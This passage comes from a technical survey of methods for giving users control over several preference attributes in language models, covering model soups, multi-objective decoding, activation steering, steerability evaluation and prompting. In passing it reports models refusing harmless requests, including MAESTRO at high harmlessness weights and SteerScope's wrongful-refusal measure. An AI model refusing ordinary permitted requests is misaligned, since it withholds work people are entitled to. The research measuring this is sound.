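This also reduces the memory needed per user. If an operator merged the parameters into a full model for each user, a hundred users with different preference weights would need a hundred 14-gigabyte models in memory, unless the operator swapped them in and out. With separate adapters, all the users share $W_0$, and only the numbers $\lambda_i$ differ. Each rank-8 adapter adds about 0.3% to the parameters the system uses for every token. The operator does need software that can apply different coefficients within a batch of requests, whereas DPA works with any system that accepts a prompt.

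Unlike DPA, blending parameters guarantees continuous control. A small change in $\lambda$ makes a small change in every parameter, and therefore in the model's output probabilities. The control can still be inaccurate, since a blend may give users less of an attribute than they would expect from the blending weights.

Soups are not trained on intermediate preference weights, which is a better objection to them than storage, but the experimental evidence is mixed on how much this matters. MAESTRO and MO-ODPO both train on such weights. MAESTRO beat both kinds of soup, but MO-ODPO did not dominate a simple blend of two single-attribute models.

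## Adding preferences in output probabilities and activations

Averaging parameters is convenient, but it doesn't always give the best trade-off between attributes. A system can instead combine the probabilities that the models assign to responses, without changing their parameters. For ideally trained models, there is an exact rule for combining these probabilities.

### Why adding rewards means multiplying probabilities

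Suppose a developer trains one model per attribute, all from the same reference model and with the same penalty strength $\beta$. If training succeeds perfectly, model $i$ follows the best-solution formula from the first section for its own reward $r_i$, so the ratio $\pi_i/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ equals $e^{r_i/\beta}$ up to a constant that doesn't depend on the response. For a user with weights $w_i$, the best solution contains the factor $e^{\sum_i w_i r_i/\beta}$, which is the product of the separate factors $e^{r_i/\beta}$, each raised to the power $w_i$. Substituting the ratios gives

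$$\pi_w(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\prod_i \left(\frac{\pi_i(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{w_i}$$

If the weights add up to one, the reference model cancels and leaves $\pi_w \propto \prod_i \pi_i^{w_i}$. To apply the rule, we raise each model's probability to the power of its weight, multiply the results and rescale the products to add up to one. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) derive this rule in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* and extend it to penalties other than the KL divergence.

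An example with two responses confirms it. The reference model writes both equally often, and $\beta$ is 1.

| | Response 1 | Response 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward on the first attribute | 2 | 0 |
| Reward on the second attribute | 0 | 1 |
| Probability from the first model | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Probability from the second model | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Average of the two probabilities | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Normalised product with equal weights | 0.62 | 0.38 |

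With equal weights, the responses have weighted-sum rewards of 1 and 0.5. A model trained directly on those rewards would write the first response with probability $\sigma(0.5)$, or 0.62, which matches the product.

Averaging two models' output probabilities is equivalent to tossing a coin to decide which model answers. Using the geometric mean instead, rescaled so the probabilities sum to 100%, makes the most difference for compromises. Suppose one model gives three responses probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and the other gives them 1%, 9% and 90%. The average gives the middle response 9%, while the rescaled geometric mean gives it 32%, because neither model gives it a very low probability.

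When the weights don't add up to one, the reference model no longer cancels, and the rule becomes

$$\pi_w(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1-\sum_i w_i}\,\prod_i \pi_i(y \mid x)^{w_i}$$

Without this correction, the product counts the reference model's probabilities too many or too few times. If the reference model in the example wrote the first response only 20% of the time and both weights were 1, the correct probability for that response would be 40%, but the uncorrected product gives 15%. The weights in DPA's direction ⟨0.8, −0.6⟩ add up to 0.2, so the reference model would need an exponent of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. If the models had different penalty strengths $\beta_i$, each weight $w_i$ in the formula would become $w_i\beta_i/\beta$, where $\beta$ is the desired penalty strength for the combined model.

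The rule also requires a KL penalty. Shi and colleagues give an example with four responses and no penalty. The first response scores 1 on one attribute and −1 on the other, and the second has the reverse scores. The third scores ½ on both attributes, and the fourth scores 0 on both. A model trained on the first attribute always writes the first response, and a model trained on the second always writes the second. With equal weights, the third response is best, but the models' probabilities can't be used to tell it from the fourth, because neither model ever writes either one. With a KL penalty, each model gives some probability to lower-scoring responses, and those probabilities preserve the ranking.

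### Multi-Objective Decoding

Multiplying and rescaling the probabilities of every possible response is infeasible, so Shi and colleagues' method, Multi-Objective Decoding (MOD), applies the rule one token at a time. At each step, every model computes its probabilities for the next token, and MOD chooses the token whose probabilities have the highest product. This amounts to taking a weighted sum of the models' logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities.

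Combining the models' probabilities token by token is an approximation because it ignores how each model would continue. Suppose two models, with equal weights, each open with A half the time and with B half the time. After A they continue identically. After B, one model continues with X 99% of the time and the other with Y 99% of the time. The product rule gives A a probability of 83% when applied to whole responses, because every response that opens with B is unlikely under one of the models. It gives A only 50% when applied to the first token alone.

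Always taking the top-scoring token can also miss the best complete response. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that token-level decoding may reduce performance.

Real models also only approximate the ideal solutions in the derivation. Shi and colleagues prove that the resulting loss is at most $2e^{C}L$, where $L$ is the largest error in any response's log-probability and $C$ limits how far the models are from the reference. However, $L$ applies to whole responses, so small errors at each token can add up to a large one over a long answer.

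The main drawback is that every model has to run at every step. With three attributes, each token takes about three times as much computation as with a single model of the same size, and all the models have to be in memory. Low-rank adapters reduce the memory needed. The advantage over parameter averaging is that the models only have to share a set of tokens, not an architecture and starting point. The two methods give the same result if the models differ only in a final linear layer, since averaging that layer's parameters also averages the logits.

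Shi and colleagues tested MOD on Llama 2 7B models trained with PPO. With equal weights on helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, MOD's overall reward was 12.8% higher than that of Rewarded Soups. MOD also had a better Pareto front than Rewarded Soups for each pair of these attributes. However, models retrained on the weighted-sum reward did better than MOD when balancing harmlessness and humour.

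Another experiment combined a 7-billion-parameter coding model with two 13-billion-parameter assistants. The exact rule doesn't cover this combination because the coding model came from supervised fine-tuning. With weights of 0.75, 0.10 and 0.15, the combination scored 45.1 on a coding test and 44 in mathematics, compared with 41.7 and 33 for the coding model alone. With nearly equal weights, the coding score fell to 22.0, lower than any of the three models scored alone.

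MOD also accepts negative weights. Shi and colleagues combined a model trained for better answers with one trained for safer answers, and moved the weights from (1, 0) to (5, −4). The harmlessness score fell from −8.3 to −14.9. Helpfulness rose from 7.3 to 8.7 at (4, −3) but dropped to 7.5 at (5, −4), where Rewarded Soups produced only a repeated word.

### How activation steering works

Activation steering needs only one model, and it acts while the model is computing its next token. A language model passes each token through dozens of layers, and each layer produces a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. To steer towards a trait such as formality, a developer proceeds as follows:

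1. Ask the model the same questions with instructions to be formal and with instructions to avoid formality, and collect the responses.
2. Record the activations at a chosen layer, average them over each set of responses, and subtract one average from the other.
3. While the model writes, multiply this difference by a chosen strength and add it to the activations at that layer.

In symbols, with $\bar h_+$ and $\bar h_-$ for the two averages and $\alpha$ for the strength,

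$$v = \bar h_+ - \bar h_-, \qquad h' = h + \alpha v$$

If two of the activations average (3, 1) in formal responses and (1, 2) in the others, that part of the steering vector is (2, −1), and a strength of 0.5 adds (1, −0.5) to those activations. A negative strength makes the response less formal. The model's parameters stay the same, and the operator can change the strength from one request to the next.

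Developers have begun to use steering vectors for individual users. *SteerX* (2025) derives them from a user's past responses. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) describes an assistant that stores a direction and a strength for each user and category of preference, and updates them from the user's feedback.

*Letting Tutor Personas Speak Up for LLMs* (2026) instead learns one direction from tutoring dialogues and gives each tutor a separate strength. Long replies influenced training more than short ones, so at full strength the vector pushed the model too hard to keep writing. The method adds an overall scaling factor to control this. Length can therefore distort steering vectors as well as reward scores.

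### Steering vectors and preference directions

Steering vectors and DPA's preference weights are different objects, though researchers call both "directions". A preference direction has one number per attribute and combines the attribute scores of a finished response. A steering vector has thousands of numbers, which need not correspond to attributes, and it changes the model's computation before the model outputs a word. Multiplying a preference direction by ten doesn't change how it ranks responses, but doing the same to a steering vector could make the output incoherent.

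Adding them also has different consequences. Adding two preference directions always adds their rewards, because the weighted sum is linear. After an activation changes, however, the rest of the network still has to process it, and that part is not linear. If $F$ stands for the remaining computation, then

$$F(h + a + b) \approx F(h) + Ja + Jb$$

where $J$ contains the slopes of $F$ at $h$. This holds for small vectors $a$ and $b$, but it can fail badly for larger ones. Suppose a trait score follows the curve $100\,\sigma(z)$, $z$ starts at 0, and each of two vectors adds 2 to it. One vector raises the score from 50 to 88. Both together raise it to 98, far from the 126 that adding the two effects would predict.

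*FleetPilot* (2026), which derives steering vectors from a user's history, cautions that this approximation doesn't guarantee that behaviour will change steadily with steering strength. The approximation also doesn't show that the contrast between two sets of examples isolates the user's preference. For example, if someone's favourite answers are all about cooking and the rejected ones are about tax, the vector may capture the topic as well as the style. Adding a helpfulness vector to a brevity vector therefore may not produce the response with the highest sum of helpfulness and brevity scores, and experiments are needed to show how well steering vectors combine.

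### What happens when vectors are combined

Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026), in *ORBIT*, measured two causes of interference. Vectors for different traits can differ in length by a factor of up to 2.8 at one layer, so the longest dominates the sum. They can also point in conflicting directions. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the vectors for a concise tone and an expert tone had a cosine similarity of −0.45, so adding them cancelled part of each.

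Ghasemi and colleagues steered three models towards one to three of five conversational tones. GPT-4o-mini rated each tone from 0 to 10. The table gives the geometric mean of the changes in these ratings, with a minus sign unless every requested tone improved. ORBIT is their alternative to adding vectors.

| Model | Addition, 1 tone | Addition, 2 tones | Addition, 3 tones | ORBIT, 1 tone | ORBIT, 2 tones | ORBIT, 3 tones |
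|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.52 | 0.44 | −0.13 | 2.76 | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.31 | 1.18 | −0.02 | 3.30 | 1.42 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.54 | 0.26 | −0.07 | 2.94 | 0.92 | 0.24 |

With three tones, addition no longer improved all of them on any model. Some of this decline arises because the measure becomes stricter as the number of tones grows. ORBIT rotates the part of an activation that lies in the space of the requested traits, without changing its length, and only at tokens that oppose a trait. All of ORBIT's results stayed positive, although its gains also shrank. It sets the mix of traits at each token according to which ones the token opposes most, so a user who asks for both concision and expertise cannot ask for twice as much of one as of the other.

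Conflicts are hardest to avoid when a user wants one of two related traits without the other. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (Ogasawara, Oozeer et al., 2026) gives the example of a therapy chatbot that should be warm but not sycophantic. The unsteered model scored 85.0% for sycophancy and 61.5% for warmth. Steering against sycophancy reduced it to 46.0% but also cut warmth to 26.5%. Adding a warmth vector at the same time raised warmth only to 30.0%.

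To fix this, Ogasawara and colleagues change coordinates so that each trait has its own axis. This raised warmth to 42% or 43%, depending on the version, with sycophancy at 51.5%. Warmth was still well below its original level, which they attribute partly to a real link between the traits. In their formulas, adding a fixed amount along a new axis is the same as adding the original vector, so the improvement probably comes from changing how far the system moves each trait.

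Ogasawara and colleagues also found that increasing the strength setting can weaken a trait. For a power-seeking trait, the score peaked at a strength of about 0.5 and fell beyond it. They identified the useful range for each vector and rescaled it to run from −1 to 1. They also tried moving every activation to a chosen level along the vector instead of shifting it by a fixed amount, which is closer to setting a target score than to setting a weight. The two approaches steered about equally well.

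*Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) also reports that added vectors interfere, and proposes adapting them in sequence.

In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) report the most extensive test on users' style preferences. They extracted vectors for 36 preferences, such as a formal tone, emojis or rhyme, and tuned the layer and strength for each. Even when applied one at a time, some vectors worked better than others. Bullet points, formality and rhetorical questions were among the easiest traits to produce in both models, while rhyme, screenplay format and third-person narration were among the hardest. Some vectors that worked on short questions lost much of their effect when the model had to write a summary or an email.

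Subbiah and colleagues then combined pairs of vectors in five ways. The table shows how many points the trait scores fell, on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with steering for each trait alone. It also gives coherence scores for the responses. The researchers considered responses that scored below 75 somewhat incoherent.

| How the vectors were combined | Qwen 2.5 7B: trait points lost | Qwen: coherence | Llama 3.1 8B: trait points lost | Llama: coherence |
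|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap removed, then added | 28.5 | 36.8 | 15.7 | 56.0 |
| Added at different layers | 26.6 | 40.5 | 18.9 | 47.7 |
| Average of the tuned vectors | 29.9 | 47.9 | 19.9 | 65.0 |
| Average at equal length, layer 16 | 40.1 | 97.0 | 25.7 | 94.5 |
| Average at equal length, layer 20 | 20.1 | 75.9 | 22.7 | 87.6 |

No method fully preserved both traits. Removing the overlap between the vectors gave the least coherent responses on Qwen, so overlap can't be the only problem. When two vectors worked best at different layers, this method simply added each at its own layer. Giving the vectors equal lengths and averaging them kept the text coherent, but one trait often dominated.

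In tests on summaries and emails with four vectors, most methods produced little or no sign of the requested traits. Text steered with the equal-length averages became more coherent as vectors were added, apparently because the steering became weaker. Averaging four vectors gives each a quarter of the shared strength, so a developer would have to retune the strength whenever a user added a preference. Subbiah and colleagues used language models as judges, and larger models may behave differently.

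### SteerScope and the side effects of steering

A steered response can show the requested trait and still be worse in other ways. To measure this, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built a test suite called SteerScope in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*. They compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on versions of Google's Gemma 2 with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. Each method had to make the model express one of up to 500 concepts. Besides the concept itself, SteerScope measures eleven possible side effects, covering fluency and relevance, capabilities such as knowledge and mathematics, and safety, which includes wrongful refusals, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to jailbreaks.

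On both models, any activation-steering method that made the model express the concept more strongly than a prompt written by another language model did also caused greater side effects on average. The strongest steering method, A-PSR, learns a direction for every layer and adjusts the strength at each token. On the larger model, it raised concept expression by 1.30 points on a scale from 0 to 2, but worsened the eleven side-effect measures by an average of 12% of their ranges.

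This average gives every side effect equal weight, which is debatable. When Yang and colleagues drew the weights uniformly at random, the prompt remained unbeaten in more than 99.8% of draws on both models. When most of the weight fell on a few measures, it remained unbeaten in 89% of draws on the smaller model and 92% on the larger one.

The next table gives separate results for the 9-billion-parameter model on English prompts. All three columns use scales from 0 to 2, and a negative loss is an improvement.

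| Method | Gain in concept expression | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Fixed one-sentence prompt | 1.45 | 0.51 | −0.03 |
| A-PSR | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| ReFT-r1 (one learned direction) | 1.24 | 0.91 | 0.22 |
| Difference of averages | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 |

The last row is the simple method described above, which subtracts one set of average activations from another. It produced less than half the effect of the first prompt and lost about ten times as much relevance. Methods that learned their vectors from examples of the desired output generally had better trade-offs. A developer might still choose steering, since A-PSR expressed the concept more strongly than the first prompt and stayed more relevant than the second.

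The effects on capability and safety varied more. Some weak interventions improved scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and reversing the vector removed the gain or turned it into a loss, so the side effect depended on what the vector represented and not only on how much it disturbed the model. The methods' rankings on wrongful refusals had little or negative correlation with their rankings on most other measures. A developer who checks only fluency and knowledge could therefore miss that a model has started refusing harmless requests.

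Side effects also tended to grow on unfamiliar prompts. When Yang and colleagues repeated the test in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, the larger model's outputs expressed the concept slightly more strongly with the difference-of-averages method, but their loss of relevance rose from 0.38 to 0.67.

SteerScope takes its concepts from a catalogue of features found inside Gemma models, and prompts for them even where they don't fit the question. A user's preference for a shorter or more formal answer may be easier to satisfy without harming relevance. Yang and colleagues also steered towards one concept at a time, so their figures don't include the interference between vectors that the other studies found.

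## How well control holds across attributes and users

Showing that users can control a model takes four checks. When a user changes a setting, the answers should move in the right direction and by the right amount, and the other attributes should not change. An evaluator other than the scorer used in training should also agree that the result suits the user. A method can pass one check and fail the others. Kendall's tau, a metric reported for MOC, measures only the direction.

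Hypervolume also can't detect a change of the wrong size, because it is calculated from a model's results without regard to which setting produced each one. Suppose two models can each write three kinds of answer, with scores for helpfulness and brevity shown in brackets.

| Weight on helpfulness | Weight on brevity | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | (90, 20) | (90, 20) |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | (90, 20) | (70, 70) |
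| 0.5 | 0.5 | (70, 70) | (20, 90) |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | (20, 90) | (20, 90) |
| 0 | 1 | (20, 90) | (20, 90) |

Both models have the same Pareto front and hypervolume (5,700, measured from (0, 0)). In both, raising the weight on an attribute never lowers that attribute's reward. Model X gives each user the best of the three answers, but Model Y gives the user with equal weights a short and nearly useless one, so that user's weighted-sum reward is 55 instead of 70.

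To catch this, an evaluator has to compare each result with what the user at that setting asked for. This takes only a subtraction when the user sets target scores. With preference weights, the evaluator also has to know the best achievable result at each setting, which usually means training a separate model for each one, as MAESTRO's developers did for 11 settings.

### Measuring calibration and side effects

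*A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) measured both the size of the requested change and the side effects. The tests used ordinary models that take instructions in words, so the results concern prompting, but the same measures would work for any method of control.

The task was to rewrite a text. Chang and colleagues described each text by four numbers that fixed formulas calculate, so that a judge's mistakes could not be confused with the model's:

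- **Reading difficulty** is the Flesch-Kincaid grade, which rises with the length of sentences and the number of syllables per word.
- **Formality** is the Heylighen-Dewaele score. Nouns, adjectives, prepositions and articles raise it, and pronouns, verbs, adverbs and interjections lower it.
- **Lexical diversity** measures how long a text runs, on average, before it starts to repeat its words.
- **Length** is the word count.

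They rescaled each number so that 0 to 1 spanned the middle 95% of values in a set of 8,303 news articles, Reddit posts, passages from novels, and television synopses. For length, that range is 78 to 1,509 words. Every text and every request is then a point in a four-dimensional "goal space".

Write $z_0$ for the original text, $z^*$ for the point the user wants and $\hat z$ for the point the model reaches. The steering error is the distance $\|z^* - \hat z\|$. Chang and colleagues split it into a part along the line of the request and a part at right angles to it:

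$$\text{miscalibration} = \frac{\text{error along the request}}{\|z^* - z_0\|}, \qquad \text{orthogonality} = \frac{\text{error at right angles to the request}}{\|\hat z - z_0\|}$$

Suppose a user wants reading difficulty to rise by 0.4 and formality to stay the same, but the model raises reading difficulty by 0.3 and formality by 0.4. The rise in reading difficulty is 0.1 short of the requested 0.4, so miscalibration is 0.25. The text has moved a total distance of 0.5 and a sideways distance of 0.4, so orthogonality is 0.8. The steering error is 0.41. Orthogonality is the sine of the angle between the requested and actual changes, so it is 0 when the model moves straight towards the goal and 1 when it moves only sideways.

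The main test had 64 texts with 32 goals each. Each goal was to change three of the four numbers by 0.1 to 0.7 and keep the fourth the same. Chang and colleagues sampled the goals evenly from the whole space, so that rare requests such as "more formal but shorter" counted as much as common ones. The prompts used "slightly" for changes below 0.2 and "much" for changes above 0.5. Because these words are vague, the scoring grouped changes into the same bands.

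The evaluation covered 16 models, including four from the GPT series up to GPT-4.1, Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, and Qwen3. GPT-4.1 had the lowest median steering error, 0.429, and Llama 3.3 70B had 0.452. Picking levels at random gave 0.770.

Larger models were better calibrated. For Llama 3.1, median miscalibration fell from 0.667 with 8 billion parameters to 0.455 with 70 billion. Side effects hardly improved. The best median orthogonality of any model was 0.718, from Llama 3.3 70B, which corresponds to an angle of 46°. In a typical rewrite, the unrequested change was therefore about as large as the requested one. (A move in a purely random direction through four dimensions has a median orthogonality of about 0.91.)

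Part of the cause is that the models tend to change some attributes together. When Llama 3.3 70B had to make a text harder to read, with no instruction about formality, it usually made the text more formal as well. Its median steering error was 0.404 when the user wanted difficulty and formality to move in the same direction and 0.535 when the user wanted them to move in opposite directions. The formulas don't require this link, since a text can have both long sentences and many pronouns. The link resembles the one between helpfulness and length, which DPA users have to counteract with a negative weight.

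Better prompts brought the amount of change closer to what was requested. With Llama 3.1 8B, giving specific editing instructions without an order to leave everything else alone reduced miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444. No wording fixed the side effects, not even an explicit instruction to change nothing else. Generating several rewrites and keeping the one with the lowest steering error worked better. With four attempts, Llama 3.1 8B reached a steering error of 0.404, better than GPT-4.1 with one attempt, so the model can write suitable responses but seldom does. Each further doubling of the number of attempts lowered the median error by at most 0.031.

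### What reinforcement learning repaired

Chang and colleagues next trained Llama 3.1 8B with reinforcement learning that penalized steering error. They simplified the task to two attributes, reading difficulty and formality, and requested a change in only one of them per prompt. The table gives averages on texts the model had not seen. These figures aren't comparable with those above, because the task was easier.

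| Model | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Before training, best of 128 attempts | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained on miscalibration alone | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Trained on orthogonality alone | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |
| Trained on the full steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

Training cut the steering error by 60%, to well below the best of 128 attempts. Almost all of the improvement was in calibration. Orthogonality rose slightly, from 0.147 to 0.160. (The running text of the paper gives 0.121 for the trained model, which in the results table belongs to the best of 128 attempts.)

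The low starting value doesn't reflect better control, however, because before training the model copied the original text unchanged in 13% of cases, and a copy has no side effects. After training, it made real changes, and its side effects were about as large relative to those changes as before. The results with the two partial rewards show why an evaluator needs both measures. A model trained only to avoid side effects almost eliminated them, but it followed the request less closely than a model that leaves the text unchanged, which would have a miscalibration of 1.

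After training, average orthogonality was nearly the same whether a prompt asked for both attributes to move in the same direction (0.322) or in opposite directions (0.317). Before training, the scores were 0.216 and 0.330, where lower scores are better. Chang and colleagues present the narrower gap as a sign that the model learned to control the two attributes more independently, but the gap narrowed mainly because the model got worse at the easier, same-direction requests. It improved by only 0.013 on the harder, opposite-direction ones.

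One example shows a problem with the formulas used to score attributes. When asked to make a news story less formal, the trained model replaced "thrust into the limelight" with "totally getting roasted" and padded the text with similar phrases. Formality fell by 17 points, as requested. But the average sentence grew from 23 to 33 words, which raised the measured reading level by nearly three school grades, although few readers would find the slang version harder. The formulas served as both the training reward and the test, so the experiment doesn't independently check their accuracy. In a separate comparison using rewrites from the untrained model, Llama 3.1 8B judged which of two texts had more of an attribute. It agreed with the formulas 84% of the time for length, 73% for both reading difficulty and formality, and 67% for diversity.

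### Whether plain instructions are enough

Developers have little reason to train a model on numerical weights if users can get the right result by typing "a bit shorter, please." *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both* (Labroo, Sheth et al., 2026) cites evidence that prompting controls single concepts better than many methods that change a model's internal representations.

Experiments suggest that instructions control the direction of a change fairly reliably but its size poorly. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation*, put settings such as "formality: 2/7" in front of prompts for Qwen3-8B and had GPT-5-mini rate the results on the same 1-to-7 scale. Each one-point increase in a setting raised the rating by only 0.32 points on average, so moving a setting from 1 to 7 raised it by about two points out of a possible six.

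Their alternative compares the model's probabilities with and without the phrase that expresses the preference, and multiplies the difference by a number that the user controls with a slider:

$$\log p_\lambda = \log p_{\text{without}} + \lambda\,\big(\log p_{\text{with}} - \log p_{\text{without}}\big)$$

At $\lambda = 0$ the phrase has no effect, at 1 it has its ordinary effect, and at 3 it shifts the log-probabilities three times as far. This is the previous section's rule for multiplying probabilities, but with one model and two prompts instead of two models. The method needs no training and raised the slope from 0.32 to 0.61, still well short of 1. The judge agreed only moderately with human raters, so the exact slopes are uncertain.

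Two other works are consistent with this. *SENSESHIFT* (2026) describes a small test in which GPT-4o-mini wrote happy, neutral and sad story endings. Adding "very" to the request barely changed the endings' automatic sentiment scores, which rarely reached either extreme. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) introduces a benchmark for controlling one concept at a time and reports that performance falls steadily as requests become more specific.

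Controlling a trait is harder when the prompt also specifies a second one. Labroo and colleagues asked three models to write arguments, stories and descriptions with a given level of a trait, from 0 to 4. They then added a second trait that should be independent of the first, pairing humour with persuasiveness, clarity with politeness, and formality with assertiveness. GPT-4.1 compared the texts in pairs to rank them by the first trait. The table gives the rank correlation between requested and judged levels, averaged here over the six traits and three tasks.

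| Model | One trait requested | Second trait at a random level |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.91 | 0.81 |

All three models lost accuracy, but by very different amounts. Clarity was the weakest trait. In stories, Gemma's correlation for clarity fell from 0.92 to 0.29 when the prompt also set a level of politeness, while Qwen's fell from 0.89 to 0.64. The models are similar in size, so the differences probably come more from their training. Rank correlations ignore the size of each step, so these results may overstate how well the models control these traits.

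*From Instruction to Output* (2026), a paper on prompting, also calls precise control of several attributes a significant challenge, because prompts often favour one attribute over another. A plain instruction is probably enough for one broad change, but instructions were unreliable for graded changes or several changes at once on the models tested so far. Those models are either small or no longer current, as with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o-mini, and the larger models in Chang and colleagues' study were better calibrated. It is unknown whether the largest models of late 2026 still have the same side effects.

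Direct comparisons with trained weights are even rarer. MAESTRO's prompts had much less effect on LLaMA-2-7B before training than after, but this result is weak evidence about models that follow instructions well.

### What happens with four or more attributes

Some loss of control is unavoidable as attributes are added, even for a perfect model. Suppose a user weights $k$ standardised, uncorrelated attributes equally. With the direction scaled to length one, each weight is $1/\sqrt{k}$. Choosing the best of 16 responses raises the weighted-sum reward by 1.77 standard deviations in any direction, as before, so each attribute gains

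$$\frac{1.77}{\sqrt{k}}$$

standard deviations. That is 1.25 for two attributes, 0.89 for four and 0.56 for ten. A user who asks for ten things gets about a third as much of each as a user who asks for one. Attributes that conflict reduce the gains further, and attributes that support one another increase them.

Experiments that added attributes one at a time found losses that this dilution doesn't explain. Preference vectors interfered with each other more as more were added, combined steering vectors lost much of their effect, and MOC's results followed the weights less reliably with three attributes than with two.

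*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) is the broadest study of how attributes interfere with each other, covering 67 behaviours in three open models. Side effects were widespread and often asymmetric. For example, steering towards one behaviour could strengthen a second, while steering towards the second weakened the first. Correlations between attributes can't predict this asymmetry by themselves, because a correlation is the same in both directions. The paper reports that the side effects can still be predicted before steering, and that a few underlying patterns account for most of them.

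*ProSocialAlign* (Banerjee, Layek and colleagues, 2025) tested five attributes together: empathy, sensitivity, freedom from judgement, truthfulness and helpfulness. It trains one small reward model that takes the user's weights as input and adjusts the main model's probabilities at every token. During training, the gradients for two attributes sometimes conflict, so a step that improves one worsens the other. The method then removes the conflicting part. For example, if the gradients are (1, 0) and (−1, 1), it subtracts from the first its component along the second, which leaves (0.5, 0.5) and no longer harms the second attribute.

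With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and the paper's own set of 1,400 sensitive prompts, the average weighted score was 0.829, against 0.693 when the weights were written in the prompt. With a Mistral model, the scores were 0.724 and 0.625. However, a weighted score is a poor test of control, because a system that writes better answers in every respect can score highly while ignoring the weights. For example, a response scoring 0.9 on both attributes beats one scoring 0.9 and 0.3 whether the weights are 0.8 and 0.2 or the reverse. The reward models that scored the answers had also labelled the training data.

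| Method | Most attributes combined | Model size | Who scored | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPA | 3 | 7B; 2B for three attributes | Its own reward model, a separate one, GPT-4 Turbo | Followed two weights, but the harmlessness weight had no clear effect |
| MO-ODPO | 2 | Two sizes of PaLM 2 | Training reward models, Gemini | Beat most baselines but did not dominate a blend of two models |
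| MOC | 3 | 7B | Reward models | Perfect order with two attributes, weaker with three |
| MAESTRO | 3 | 7B | Training reward models and new ones | Wide fronts, but refused innocent questions at high harmlessness |
| Preference Vectors | 4 | 8B; 3B for four attributes | Automatic scores, GPT-4o, student volunteers | Each vector worked, with growing interference |
| Added steering vectors | 4 | 7B and 8B | Language models | Little sign of the traits with four vectors |
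| ProSocialAlign | 5 | 7B and 8B | Training reward models, GPT-4o, human evaluators | Higher weighted scores than weights in the prompt |
| Plain instructions (Labroo and colleagues) | 2 | 11B to 14B | GPT-4.1 | A second trait weakened control of the first |
| Plain instructions (Chang and colleagues) | 4 | Up to 70B, and GPT-4.1 | Fixed formulas | Side effects about as large as the requested change |

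The table omits Panacea's test with ten attributes because nobody scored the responses. Few of the listed evaluations used human judges. Student volunteers ranked responses from Preference Vectors, but only at its default strengths, and Banerjee and colleagues report a human evaluation of answer quality.

### How few models can serve many preferences

Instead of fine control, a provider could offer a few ready-made settings. Kim and colleagues developed an algorithm, PALM, that builds such a set, and tested how many settings are needed. Two of their four tasks had two attributes each, one had three, and one used four of the 19 scores that ArmoRM produces. The final set for each task contained three to six models or decoding settings.

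The theory permits far larger sets. For $d$ attributes, with parameters $\mu$ and $\alpha$ that set the permitted loss, the guaranteed upper limit is

$$d\left(2 + \frac{6}{\mu}\log\frac{1}{\alpha}\right)^{d-1}$$

This allows about 560 models for two attributes and 86 million for four when $\mu = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.01$. On the four-attribute task, PALM started with a grid of 14,911 lists of weights but trained only 11 or 12 models before it could show that the rest were unnecessary, and it then kept five. PALM can skip most models because the best achievable reward is a convex function of the weights. If the best rewards at two lists of weights are 60 and 80, the best at the midpoint can't exceed 70. If a model already in the set has a reward of 69 there, training another could add at most one point.

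PALM's sets usually left a smaller worst-case loss than sets of the same size with evenly spaced or random weights. Kim and colleagues give an example in which a model had to say whether it was wrong to kill rabbits for fun. In the evenly spaced set, the response at (0.5, 0.5) was nearly the same as the one at (0, 1). PALM chose weights of about (0.70, 0.30), which produced a response different from those at both extremes.

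When the five models were also evaluated on preferences over all 19 scores, the losses grew only moderately. This suggests that many of the scores overlap and that users' choices differ in fewer than 19 ways.

These numbers may be small because fine-tuning a 3-billion-parameter model, as in the task with four attributes, produces much the same model for most weights. In that case, a few models would cover every preference without giving users much choice, because near-optimal here means close to the best reward that the same training procedure achieves. Sample answers from each model, which Kim and colleagues recommend showing to users, would reveal whether this has happened.

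### Where a user's weights come from

Most experiments assume that the weights are known. A real product has to obtain them, and there are four main ways to do so.

Users can set the weights directly with numbers or sliders. Kim and colleagues object that people can't choose suitable weights before they have seen what the weights do. Zhang and colleagues built sliders from 0 to 3 and excluded negative values because users would find them hard to interpret. DPA needs negative values when a user wants less verbosity, although a slider labelled "brevity" would avoid the problem.

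In Zhang and colleagues' interface, GPT-5.3 finds the preferences in a user's prompt and turns each into a control. "Funny" becomes a slider, and "3 paragraphs" becomes a number that the user can change. Words alone give only coarse control. Chang and colleagues' prompts distinguished just three sizes of change in each direction, and even these depend on how the model interprets "slightly".

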